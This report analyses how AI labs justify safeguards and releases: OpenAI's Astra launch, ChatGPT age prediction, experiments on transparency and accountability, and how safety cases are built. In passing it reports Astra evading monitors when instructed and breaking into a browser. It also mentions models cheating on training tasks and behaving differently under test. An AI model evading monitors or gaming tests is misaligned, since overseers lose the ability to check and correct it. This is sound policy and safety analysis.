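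These results are encouraging, but OpenAI later qualified them. On 9 September, it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that the absence of failures in its tests did not establish that Astra would be reliable elsewhere. The card had already disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. When OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

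The danger was also real. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser and gave it no advice. After 29 hours, it broke into a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and it took 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

The August posts explain why OpenAI slowed down, and the September post explains why its framework now permitted a release. None of them argues that Astra should be released. The system card similarly says that OpenAI's leaders determined that the safeguards "are sufficient for Astra's public launch". Someone could agree that the safeguards are sufficient by OpenAI's standard and still ask what the public gains from the release that would justify the remaining risk.

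OpenAI has partly answered this. On 7 August it wrote that models like Astra should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. It adds in the system card that advanced hacking abilities are becoming more widely available, so defenders need to work faster. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, told reporters in August that there was an urgent need to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI. Together these remarks suggest a serious argument that defenders should get a head start, because other developers will soon have models this good and some of their users will be criminals.

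But that is an argument for giving Astra to defenders, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. It does little to support a general release, because OpenAI had deliberately made the general version poor at some of the work defenders do. Defenders often confirm that a flaw is real by writing a small program that exploits it. In OpenAI's tests, the general version of Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, the access programme for approved defenders.

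The benefits of a general release must therefore lie mostly elsewhere, in programming, science and office work. OpenAI promotes these in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, which opens with the model's abilities and record scores, including 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. In the system card, OpenAI explains that this score may be inflated because Astra had probably seen some of the flaws before. Customers could find the benefits in the launch post and the dangers in the safety documents, but OpenAI does not weigh one against the other when it explains the decision in the two September safety documents.

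OpenAI was more open about drawbacks in its 1 September post. It warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to hacking. It expected these interruptions to be more frequent at launch than it ultimately wanted. It did not estimate how many people they would affect, or name a result that would make it withdraw the model. The post ends with a general promise to slow down if protections are not good enough. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) observed that the model raised new questions about "how to safely deploy" such systems, so an outside reporter, too, had assumed that OpenAI would deploy it.

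### Guessing users' ages

OpenAI's age checks affect all ChatGPT users, most of whom have no interest in weapons or hacking. In September 2025, the company's head announced in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) that it was building a system to estimate whether each user was under 18. The system would give teenagers a more restricted version of ChatGPT and treat users as teenagers when it was unsure. OpenAI introduced it in January 2026.

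OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a system that uses the age of an account, the times of day when its owner is active, changes in usage over time and the user's stated age. If the system estimates that the user may be under 18, ChatGPT restricts material such as graphic violence, sexual role play and depictions of self-harm. Adults given the restricted version can prove their age with a selfie to Persona, an outside company. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona may also take an identity document, deletes what it receives within seven days and does not pass the image on to OpenAI. Anyone who objects to having their age predicted can use this check instead, where it is available.

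Of the documents behind these decisions, Altman's essay is the most explicit about burdening one group to protect another. He says that the principles of privacy, freedom for adults and protection for teenagers conflict, and for teenagers he ranks safety above the other two. He admits that asking for identification is "a privacy compromise for adults" but calls it a worthy tradeoff, and he accepts that some people will disagree.

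The January post gives no error rate, which matters a great deal when most users are adults. Suppose 10% of a million users are teenagers, and the system correctly identifies 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for teenagers. It would put 90,000 teenagers and 45,000 adults in the restricted version, so a third of the people in it would be adults. If OpenAI made the system more cautious and it mistook 10% of adults, there would be as many adults as teenagers. These figures are invented, but OpenAI's decision to restrict people whenever the system is unsure does increase the share of adults in the restricted version.

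TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were getting stuck in the teenage version. Many of them minded the extra step less than being misjudged by a chatbot and then having to hand over more personal information to correct it. An updated prediction can also move an adult's account from the adult version to the teenage one later if they have not verified their age. Once they verify, OpenAI stops predicting their age.

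Some of the drawbacks affect teenagers. Under the rules Altman described, ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with them, even to help with a story. If a teenager seemed suicidal, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and the danger was imminent. This could save lives. It could also discourage a teenager with abusive parents from asking for help, a risk Altman's essay does not mention.

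OpenAI considered some alternatives, at least briefly. It already applied extra protections to users who gave an age under 18. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) called parental controls the most reliable option for families until the new system was ready. OpenAI did not explain why parental controls and stated ages would be inadequate in the long run, though the obvious answer is that children lie about their age and many parents never set up the controls. It also did not say what result, such as misclassifying too many adults as minors, would make it drop the system.

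Press reports suggest other motives. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* placed the announcement after a wave of stories and lawsuits accusing chatbots of contributing to teenagers' suicides. Reuters' *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026) noted that the company was preparing to allow adult content. Neither motive makes the protection less valuable, but adult content changes what the protection should be compared with. If the checks are what allow OpenAI to offer sexual material, the better comparison for a parent is between ChatGPT with both and ChatGPT with neither, rather than between ChatGPT with and without the checks. Altman partly acknowledged the connection in his essay, which defends giving adults more freedom, including flirtatious conversation if they ask for it.

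### Holding back and going ahead

The table applies the five-item test to these decisions, with Astra's pause and release on separate lines because OpenAI needed different reasons for them.

| Decision | Purpose | Alternatives | Benefits | Costs | What would reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 | Clear | Weaker and stricter protections | Stated | Stated, without figures | Stated |
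| Limiting Mythos Preview | Clear | General release | Stated | Missing | Hinted at |
| Pausing work on Astra | Clear | Barely discussed | Stated | Stated, partly with figures | Stated |
| Releasing Astra | Vague | Limited access for some features, but not withholding the model | Brief | Stated, without figures | Vague |
| Age prediction in ChatGPT | Clear | Briefly discussed | Stated | Stated, without figures | Missing |

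Only the ASL-3 protections pass, and Anthropic failed to apply them to its contractors for eleven months, so a lab can explain a safeguard well and still make a serious mistake in running it.

The release of Astra has the weakest justification of the five. Mythos Preview is an especially useful comparison because both models could find and exploit unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems. Anthropic explained holding Mythos Preview back by describing what might happen if everyone had it, while OpenAI explained releasing Astra by describing its safeguards. Company style doesn't fully explain this difference, because Anthropic's card for Fable 5, two months after the one for Mythos Preview, also gave no reason for releasing the model. Anthropic likewise gave reasons for Opus 4's extra protections but none for its launch.

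So in these cases the labs did argue more fully about whether to act when they were holding something back. This is to be expected, because people assume that a company will sell what it makes, and customers and investors want an explanation when it doesn't. A decision to hold back also has an obvious alternative to compare it with, the product that people would otherwise have had. When a company goes ahead, the company itself has to raise the possibility of not releasing the product, and its safety framework may require it to judge only whether the safeguards are good enough.

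There are exceptions. Anthropic gave little public explanation for keeping its Model 2 system internal. Age prediction is also hard to classify, because it restricts some users but helps OpenAI offer more to others.

Another explanation fits the same cases about as well. Labs may give reasons when the people who will notice a decision's drawbacks are also the people reading the announcement. Adults who have to send a selfie to an unfamiliar company will complain, and Altman wrote directly to them. The people most at risk if someone misuses Astra may never have heard of it. If this explanation is right, a lab would also justify a release at length when its own customers disliked it, and would say little about a restriction that only strangers noticed.

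Four cases can suggest a pattern like this but cannot show how common it is, especially since these four are more prominent and better documented than most of a lab's announcements. A better study would collect every safeguards announcement and release post from several labs over a fixed period, and have people who did not know the hypothesis score each one against the five items. It should also include minor releases, which a lab may not think worth defending, and decisions to hold back that became public only through leaks.

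## Experiments on how explanations affect readers and decision-makers

Anthropic's longer report on the ASL-3 protections had about one page on reasons and thirteen on implementation. This balance matters if a long description of careful work wins readers' approval by itself, or if having to write down reasons improves people's decisions. Researchers have tested both possibilities in experiments, mostly on everyday topics such as flight searches and school rules.

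### Watching a website work

In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) had 266 people search for the same trip on an imitation travel website. Some got their results instantly. The others waited between 10 and 60 seconds and saw either a plain progress bar or a bar with a running list of the sites the program was searching and the fares it had found. Everyone got the same flights at the same prices. On a seven-point scale of how much they valued the service, people who saw the running list gave it an average of 5.36, compared with 4.96 among those who saw only the bar.

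In a second experiment, 118 people each used an instant site and a slow one, then chose between them. When the slow site displayed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. Without the display, the figures were 42% and 23%. Buell and Norton call this effect the "labor illusion". They think people who see a company working for them feel grateful and so value the service more, even when the work adds nothing to the result.

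Three hundred pages of test results in a system card might have a similar effect, but a third experiment, with 143 people, suggests that the effect would be weaker. Some participants briefly saw a list of about 100 sites the program would search, then waited 30 seconds with only a progress bar. They valued the service at 4.49, compared with 5.13 for people who watched the search and 3.82 for people who saw neither. They gave a lower rating than those who watched even though they thought the program had searched more sites, about 53 compared with 28. A system card is more like the list than the live display, because its readers learn about the work without watching it.

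In a fourth experiment, the website searched either 3 sites or 36. The number of sites had no significant effect on ratings overall, but the live display clearly raised ratings only when the website searched 36.

The effect reversed when people disliked the result. In the last experiment, 280 people used a fake dating site that found each of them a "perfect match" with a photograph. Among those who got an unattractive match, people who had watched the site work for 15 seconds valued it at 2.47, compared with 3.24 for people who had got their match instantly.

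Readers of a system card can rarely see whether a safeguard has prevented a disaster, whereas users of a dating site can look at the photograph. Buell and Norton cite earlier research in which customers who found a result hard to evaluate judged a service by how long it took. If readers of system cards do something similar, they may give a lab too much credit for a long testing section.

*Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* describes four experiments in food service, two of them in the field. When customers and employees could see each other, customers thought better of the service, and employees worked faster and to a higher standard. Publishing test results may likewise make a lab's testers more careful.

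Buell and Norton's participants were consumers rating a service they had used for about a minute. Security researchers who read a card to find out what failed are probably harder to impress. A journalist or official who skims the summary may be more like the participants. None of these experiments addressed whether the company should have offered the service at all.

### Showing the process or giving the reasons

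The political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguished two kinds of openness about a decision. *Transparency in process* means showing how people reached it, for example by publishing the minutes of their meetings. *Transparency in rationale* means giving the facts and reasons behind it. Her distinction differs from the one between implementation quality and decision justification, because evidence of implementation quality, such as a filter's test results, can be part of the rationale for releasing a model. But all five items of this report's test belong to the rationale.

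De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011), in *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, compared giving the reasons for a decision with opening up the whole discussion. In their experiments, participants read short invented accounts of decisions at a school, which revealed different amounts about each. People who learned the reasons were more willing to accept how the decision had been made. Decision-makers could meet in private and still gain much of this acceptance by explaining themselves carefully afterwards. Opening up the whole discussion worked better than explaining afterwards only when the people in it argued respectfully and rationally.

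This suggests that a lab could win as much acceptance by explaining a decision well as by publishing the minutes of its release meetings. But the researchers measured only whether people accepted a decision, which doesn't show that the decision was good.

A larger Dutch experiment found less difference between the two kinds of openness. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (2019), in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, recruited 1,546 adults and told each about a regulator of finance, education or health care. A control group read only a general description. Everyone else read that the regulator had given an offender a second chance and later imposed a penalty. Some read only about this decision, while others also read about the process, the reasons or both.

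Reading about the decisions raised trust in the regulator, though the differences between the groups accounted for only about 2% of the variation in trust. Overall, people who read the reasons for the penalty trusted the regulator no more than people who learned of it without the reasons. The comparison may understate the effect of reasons, because everyone outside the control group had already read why the regulator gave the second chance.

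Reasons did have an advantage for the education regulator, whose decision participants considered the most difficult. Releasing a dangerous model is also a difficult decision, so labs might gain from giving reasons too. However, de Fine Licht argued in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014) that transparency is less effective when a decision involves trade-offs about life, death or well-being. She based this on an experiment with more than 1,000 participants, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014). A lab might keep more support by describing its filters than by stating how many expected deaths it would accept for the sake of new medicines.

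Results elsewhere are mixed. Jacobs, in *Rationale and process transparency do not reduce perceived red tape*, reports an experiment in which neither kind of transparency changed how burdensome Americans rated getting a driving licence. *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors* found that people in a representative German sample supported a policy less if its makers had negotiated it in secret. The German result fits the reaction to the hidden limit on Fable 5.

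### Explaining decisions made with AI

*Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making* (de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht, 2020) applies Mansbridge's distinction to governments that use AI. It cites a comedy sketch in which an official types in a claimant's details and announces, "Computer says no". If the official turned the screen round and showed the claimant an incomprehensible algorithm, the claimant would see the whole process but still not know why the claim was refused.

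They divide the use of AI in government into setting goals, writing the code and putting the system to work, and recommend that officials give reasons at each stage. They think goal-setting is often highly political, because somebody has to decide how to weigh conflicting goals. A lab does the same when it decides how many biologists to turn away to stop one attacker. Their paper is an argument about what makes decisions seem legitimate, not an experiment.

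Experiments on AI give some evidence that reasons help. Henning and Langenbach report in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer. But people also care about whether they get what they want. In an online experiment with 929 participants, Pfeuffer varied how much people learned about an AI system that allocated resources, and whether the outcome was favourable. A favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of whether participants thought the system fair, trusted it, accepted it and intended to use it.

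If this carries over to safeguards, a programmer who never triggers a biology filter will probably approve of it more than a biologist it blocks, however the lab explains it. A lab that wanted to know whether its explanation was convincing would have to ask both. The comparison is loose, though, because the participants were judging an AI system's decisions, and a system card is about a company's decision to release a system.

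### When people have to justify themselves

Having to write an explanation may also change the writer's decisions. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when expecting to justify one's views to others reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse.

Much depends on whether people have already taken a position. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some expected their answers to remain anonymous, while others expected to defend their views to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose opinions they didn't know. Half wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and half afterwards.

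The researchers scored how many sides of an issue each person considered and how well the person connected them. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric got the lowest score. Someone who weighed the victims' point of view against the criminals', then supported executions only where guilt was certain, scored much higher. The results supported three predictions:

- People who knew their audience's opinions moved towards them.
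- People who didn't know those opinions, and had not yet taken a position, thought in more complex ways and anticipated objections.
- People who had already taken a position spent most of their effort defending it.

In a 2017 interview with Beck, Tetlock said that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical.

Labs usually write system cards under the less helpful conditions. By the time a card is nearly finished, the company has paid for the model and may have set a launch date, and its staff have a good idea of what investors, customers and regulators want to read. Risk reports can come months after a release. The European code has better timing because it requires some of the justification in advance.

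Participants in the 1989 experiment had a few minutes to write about each issue and nothing at stake. Lab staff have much longer, and Anthropic asks colleagues to look for weaknesses in its risk reports. But higher stakes can make people more defensive. Tetlock and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Fox and Staw, in which decision-makers put the most extra resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

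Experience doesn't necessarily protect people either. *Do the Right Thing* tested professional staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasize information their colleagues would find acceptable over the most accurate information. An engineer who has to answer to a launch team might do the same. Critics similarly worry that people who write safety cases look mainly for supporting evidence.

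### Judging the method or the result

A company can hold people accountable for how they reached a decision (*process accountability*) or for how the decision turned out (*outcome accountability*). Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, found that most laboratory research favoured process accountability. People who had to explain their methods searched for information more thoroughly, gave better-calibrated probabilities and were less likely to keep investing in a failing project because of what they had already spent.

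Patil and colleagues doubted that these benefits would carry over to real organisations. In most of the experiments, participants did not know which methods their evaluators would approve of, so they had to think about many possible objections. Employees usually know which procedure is approved and can protect themselves by following it, even when it is bad. A lab that required every card to cover the five items might therefore get boilerplate for each one.

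*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) describes three studies in which process accountability consistently improved judgement on fairly simple tasks, but this advantage did not extend to more complex ones. It may therefore not extend to deciding whether to release an AI model, which is surely a complex task.

The most realistic test was a forecasting tournament that ran from August 2014 to June 2015. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to process accountability, outcome accountability, a mixture of the two or a control group. Participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and update their answers as events unfolded. The process group had to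 follow guidelines for good forecasting. The outcome group received the same guidelines, but the researchers judged it on accuracy.

Forecasters who were held accountable did better than the control group. Those judged on outcomes were more accurate than those judged on process, and their lead grew over time. However, the process group shared its knowledge more effectively, which made other people's forecasts more accurate. Written reasons may therefore help readers even when they don't improve the writer's own decision.

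Releases are hard to judge by their outcomes because the worst outcomes are rare, so even a reckless release may cause no disaster. But a lab could make smaller predictions that are easy to check, such as how many legitimate requests its filter will block, whether outsiders will find a universal jailbreak within six months, and when a freely available model will match its own. If it published these at launch and scored them later, it would be accountable for outcomes as well as process. The predictions could also help it specify what would make it reverse its decision.

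### Testing a system card directly

None of these experiments used a system card. A direct test could use a short card for an invented model whose developer has a choice of two biology filters. Both filters catch the same share of malicious requests, but the worse one wrongly blocks ten times as many legitimate ones. They are otherwise identical. The researchers would vary three things, making eight versions of the card:

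1. **Testing.** The account of the tests takes up two pages or fifteen, with the same results.
2. **Reasons.** The card either omits the five items or includes a page about them, which describes the filter the lab rejected.
3. **Decision.** The lab chose either the better filter or the worse one.

Participants should be people who read these documents for work, such as security researchers, officials and journalists. Each would read one version, then rate how well the lab built its filter and whether it chose the right one, and list any missing information. If the longer testing section raised approval of both choices equally, that would be good evidence of a labor illusion. If the page of reasons worked as it should, it would raise approval of the better choice and lower approval of the worse one. If it raised approval of both equally, it would be persuading readers without helping them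 judge.

A real lab probably wouldn't describe its own mistake so plainly, so some versions should have a skilled writer defend the worse filter. This would test whether readers can still spot a poor decision when the writer tries to make it look good.

Recruiting enough experts would be difficult. The difference in Buell and Norton's first experiment was about 0.47 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large, researchers would need about 140 readers, half given the long testing section and half the short one. For an effect half as large, they would need about 570. Testing whether reasons help readers tell the two decisions apart would take about four times as many readers in each case, if that effect were the same size. Having each person read several short cards would reduce these numbers.

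A companion experiment could test the effect on writers. Participants with experience of AI policy would choose among several plans for releasing a model, one of which the researchers had designed to be better than the rest. Half would write about the five items before choosing and half afterwards. The researchers would count how often each group picked the better plan and how many weaknesses participants admitted in the plan they had chosen.

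## How a safety case works, and which question it answers

A safety case must contain one main claim and reasons to believe it, whereas a system card can simply report test results. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, a developer usually writes the case before a major decision, and someone else reviews it before it goes to the decision-makers. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to advanced AI, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how labs and regulators could use it. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, recommends safety cases as a way for labs to act on the plans in their frontier safety policies.

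### The parts of a safety case

The writer begins with the *scope*, which is the system the case covers and the conditions in which people will use it. For an AI model, this includes who can use it, how they get access, which safeguards apply and how long the model will be available. Buhl, Sett and colleagues describe an imaginary model with a trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free account. The scope allows for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and software that people use with the model. Once actual improvement reaches that amount, the developer has to write a new case.

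Setting the scope of a safety case can be difficult. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that developers who draw the boundary around a system too tightly leave out risks they are responsible for, while those who draw it too widely have to answer for things they can't control. Anthropic drew it too tightly when it overlooked its contractor platforms. Long adds that safety engineers usually study harm from a system's intended use. A biology filter exists to stop people who use the model in unintended ways, so its safety case has to cover them.

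The writer next states the top-level claim, which has to be about an outcome, such as "The model does not pose an unacceptable risk". "We used the best available tests" would not qualify, because it is about procedure. The writer must also define "unacceptable". In the example from Buhl and colleagues, it means a chance of at least one in ten million per year that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the writer convinces them otherwise.

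*Sub-claims* are smaller statements that together imply the top-level claim. Clymer and colleagues propose that a developer break down "this system won't cause a catastrophe" into more concrete statements, such as "the model's files won't leave the server".

The *argument* explains why the sub-claims are enough, and why the evidence supports each of them. Clymer and colleagues describe four types:

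- **Inability.** The model could not cause the harm even without restrictions.
- **Control.** The model might be able to cause the harm, but safeguards prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness.** The model could cause the harm but will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- **Deference.** AI advisers that are at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the model to be safe.

They expect developers to move down this list as models become more capable. An argument for a filter is a control argument. To make one, a developer lists the restrictions on the model, assumes some users will try the best available strategy, and shows that these users would still fail. The developer also has to consider failures that happen only when several parts of the system interact.

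*Evidence* includes test results, reports by people who tried to break the safeguards, and forecasts of how much better the model might become. *Assumptions* are what the writer takes as given, such as that customers with special access will obey the terms of service. Clymer and colleagues want developers to justify their assumptions about how people will use the system before analysing the model's behaviour.

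Finally, *defeaters* are reasons the argument might fail. Users might collectively put far more effort into tricking a model than its testers did, or a fault might be too rare to appear in tests but still appear in public use. If a model misbehaves in one in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of catching the fault, but 100 million conversations with the public would produce about 100 cases. A careful writer lists the known defeaters and either answers each one or says that it is unresolved.

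Safety engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN). Rectangles hold claims, which engineers call goals. Parallelograms hold strategies, which are the ways the writer breaks a claim into smaller ones, and circles hold references to evidence. Other shapes hold context and assumptions. Arrows lead from each claim to whatever supports it, so a reader can trace the argument from the top claim down to evidence such as test results. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), evidence from 2014 indicated that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

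### An argument that the filter is safe enough

The following example is a short safety case for the broad biology filter described earlier, which catches 95% of malicious requests. It follows the GSN layout, with each indented level supporting or explaining the one above. The lab, its evidence and its limit on risk are invented.

- **Top-level claim:** The filter keeps misuse risk acceptably low.
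  - *Scope:* The public version of one model, on every route by which people can reach it, for the next year.
  - *Definition:* Risk is "acceptably low" if the model answers, on average, no more than one malicious request per million requests of all kinds.
  - *Assumption:* About 10 requests in every million are malicious.
  - *Strategy:* Consider each way an attacker might get an answer.
    - **Sub-claim 1:** The filter catches at least 90% of malicious requests. *Evidence:* It caught 95% in a test on sample requests.
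    - **Sub-claim 2:** Attackers cannot reliably get round the filter. *Evidence:* A public challenge and a report by hired attackers.
    - **Sub-claim 3:** The filter runs on every route to the model. *Evidence:* A list of the routes, with logs from each.
    - **Sub-claim 4:** Staff would quickly notice if the filter stopped working. *Evidence:* Records of drills in which engineers switched it off without warning.

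If 10 requests in a million are malicious, a filter that catches 90% of them lets one through, which is exactly the limit. The test result of 95% leaves some margin.

A reviewer could challenge the assumption about how many requests are malicious. If 100 in a million are, a 95% catch rate lets five through, and the top-level claim is false. The reviewer could also find a mistake in the evidence, such as a route missing from the list. Or the test result might be accurate but irrelevant, because the sample requests were much cruder than a competent attacker's.

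None of these objections concerns the harmless requests that the filter blocks. A filter that blocked every request would support the top-level claim even better, because no malicious request would get past it, however cleverly worded.

### An argument for adopting the filter

A lab that wanted to defend its decision would need a safety case with a different top-level claim. That safety case would have one branch for each item in the five-item test.

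- **Top-level claim:** Adopting this filter is better than any available alternative.
  - *Scope:* The same model and year. The alternatives are no filter, the narrow filter, biology features for vetted scientists only, and a later release.
  - *Value judgement:* Stopping one malicious request is worth up to 4,000 wrongful blocks.
  - *Strategy:* Show that the aim is worthwhile, then compare the filter with each alternative.
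    - **Purpose:** The filter makes it harder for a well-funded group to design a new pathogen, and this is worth doing. *Evidence:* An assessment by biosecurity experts, and the safety argument above.
    - **Alternatives:** Each of the four would do worse. *Evidence:* The same tests on the narrow filter, and estimates of what vetting or delay would cost.
    - **Benefits:** The filter prevents harm that attackers could not cause as easily with another model. *Evidence:* The catch rate, the number of malicious requests, and tests of freely available models.
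    - **Costs:** The wrongful blocks are tolerable, including for the people who suffer most from them. *Evidence:* The wrongful-block rate, and interviews with biologists whose work the filter interrupted.
    - **Reversal:** The lab has named the conditions in which it would remove the filter, and would know if they came about. *Evidence:* The published conditions, and a schedule for testing other companies' models.

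The next table compares the evidence that the two arguments need.

| Evidence | Safety argument | Adoption argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catch rate | Needed | Needed |
| Attempts to get round the filter | Needed | Needed |
| Check of every route to the model | Needed | Needed |
| Estimate of how many requests are malicious | Needed | Needed |
| Plans for noticing a failure | Needed | Needed |
| Wrongful-block rate | Not needed | Needed |
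| Tests of the narrow filter | Not needed | Needed |
| Tests of other companies' models | Usually not needed | Needed |
| Effects on biologists and their patients | Not needed | Needed |
| How many wrongful blocks one catch is worth | Not needed | Needed |

Tests of other companies' models would also belong in the safety argument if the lab defined acceptable risk as marginal risk.

A lab with a finished safety argument therefore has much of what it needs to defend the decision. It probably measures wrongful blocks already, but it also has to judge how many of them one catch is worth, which is harder. With the figures used earlier, the broad filter is the better choice only if the lab thinks one catch is worth more than about 3,000 wrongful blocks. A lab that put the figure at 1,000 would have to give up the top-level claim and adopt the narrow filter, even though every line of the safety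 argument would still be true.

The adoption argument also has weaknesses. Nobody can prove that a measure is better than every available alternative, because a critic can always think of another one. A lab could more realistically claim that the filter is better than the alternatives on its list and explain how it compiled the list, though it could still pad the list with bad options. No experiment can establish that a catch is worth 4,000 wrongful blocks rather than 400, but critics can dispute the lab's figure more easily if the lab writes it down.

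### How safe is safe enough

An ordinary safety case requires a lab to state how much risk it considers acceptable, which many system cards do not. Published examples show how widely that limit can vary. Clymer and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, a limit of 0.1% on the chance of a catastrophe while a system is deployed, where a catastrophe might mean thousands of deaths. If the deployment lasts a year, that is 10,000 times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' example, for events of roughly similar size.

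A lab might find the stricter limit very hard to meet. Anthropic's August estimate for new biological weapons was between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade. If one lab's models raised this by a tenth, as in the earlier illustration, they would add between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade. The limit of one in ten million per year is about one in a million per decade, so the lab would exceed it by a factor of between 5 and 2,000. The lab could stop, build better safeguards or argue for a looser limit. A good argument for a looser limit would have to explain what the public gets in return.

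Buhl and colleagues push labs some way towards this. They say that a lab must justify its frontier safety policy, including why models below the chosen thresholds are safe enough, as well as show that it has followed the policy. A reviewer could then ask why the filter's limit is one malicious answer per million requests instead of three. The choice matters because the narrow filter lets through two per million on average, so it fails under a limit of one. It passes under a limit of three, and the safety argument then gives no reason to prefer either filter. But the lab could defend its limit by discussing only danger, for instance by comparing the risk it allows with the risk from natural pandemics, without mentioning benefits or blocked biologists.

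British safety regulation adds a comparison that is missing here. Under the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, whoever is responsible for a risk must keep reducing it until the burden of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A lab with the narrow filter would therefore have to explain why it had not adopted the broad one, and could point to the 3,000 extra wrongful blocks for each extra catch. But a lab with the broad filter would only have to consider even stricter protections, not explain why it had rejected a looser filter.

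This narrowness is defensible because a safety case is one input to a decision, and the board or regulator who receives it can weigh the benefits separately. Specialists in biological weapons can review an argument about those weapons without having to assess the value of a new drug. This works if someone writes down the argument about benefits and the decision-makers consider both. If nobody does, a sound safety case may seem to settle a question its writer never addressed.

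### Adding ethics to the argument

Researchers at the University of York have proposed a broader structure. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, object that safety cases for frontier AI have dealt almost exclusively with large-scale dangers, and mostly without reference to any particular use of the model. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Their overall argument has four parts:

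1. **Ethics.** The developer considers safety alongside other principles, and explains how the people affected, or their representatives, could understand and accept the trade-offs.
2. **The wider system.** This covers whatever the model is part of, such as a car or a process for discovering drugs, with its hazards, backups and human oversight.
3. **Models for one purpose.** The developer justifies the training data, test data and safety requirements for a model that does a single job, such as spotting pedestrians.
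4. **General-purpose models.** This covers dangerous abilities and the protections against them, and is where most work on frontier AI fits.

The parts of a safety case have to connect. For example, a hospital might use an AI system to recommend treatment for sepsis in intensive care. Doctors don't want it to recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. The clinical claim that this is unlikely depends on the technical claim that training penalised such recommendations.

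The ethics part makes the biggest difference to the filter. Habli and colleagues want to make sure that developers do not unjustifiably compromise other values, such as fairness and human autonomy, to achieve safety. A filter that blocked everything would fail the ethics part, even though it would pass the ordinary safety argument.

Habli and colleagues base this part on a template by Porter and colleagues, *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems*. Porter and colleagues use the format of a safety case to argue that using a system in a particular setting is ethically acceptable. They organise the argument around four principles: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy and treating them justly. Transparency supports all four. Their worked example is an imaginary robotaxi service in a city centre.

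With such a template, a lab would have to discuss benefits as well as harms, and who receives each. These are the third and fourth items of the five-item test. The principles alone do not require a comparison with other designs or a condition for reversal, so the lab would have to add branches for both. Without a branch for alternatives, it could argue that the broad filter strikes a fair balance between biologists and the potential victims of an attack, and never mention that a narrow filter exists.

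Consulting the people affected is a good idea, but the result depends on what the lab asks them, as the satire *Slurry-as-a-Service* illustrates. A lab could ask biologists how they would like to appeal a wrongful block without asking whether they want the filter.

The broader structure also works better when it is clear whom a decision affects and how. A robotaxi service has identifiable passengers, pedestrians and taxi drivers. People use a general-purpose model for thousands of things, so the lab that releases it can't describe each group's benefits and losses in detail. A hospital that builds a product on the model can describe them for its own patients. The lab can also describe them more easily for the biology filter, because it knows what the filter is for and roughly whom it inconveniences.

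### What OpenAI asks of a training run

In its guidelines of 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

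卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety guidelines for AI training"), summarised the guidelines for a Chinese financial news site. The technical part of a safety case should cover three things:

- **Alignment training.** The team checks its data and scoring systems for anything that could teach the model bad behaviour. It uses AI agents to find and repair tasks in which a model could earn a high score by cheating. It also tracks whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.
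- **Containment.** The team builds several layers of protection around the computers on which the model runs and keeps attacking them to find weaknesses. It stores the records of what the model did in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** The team sets up systems that catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

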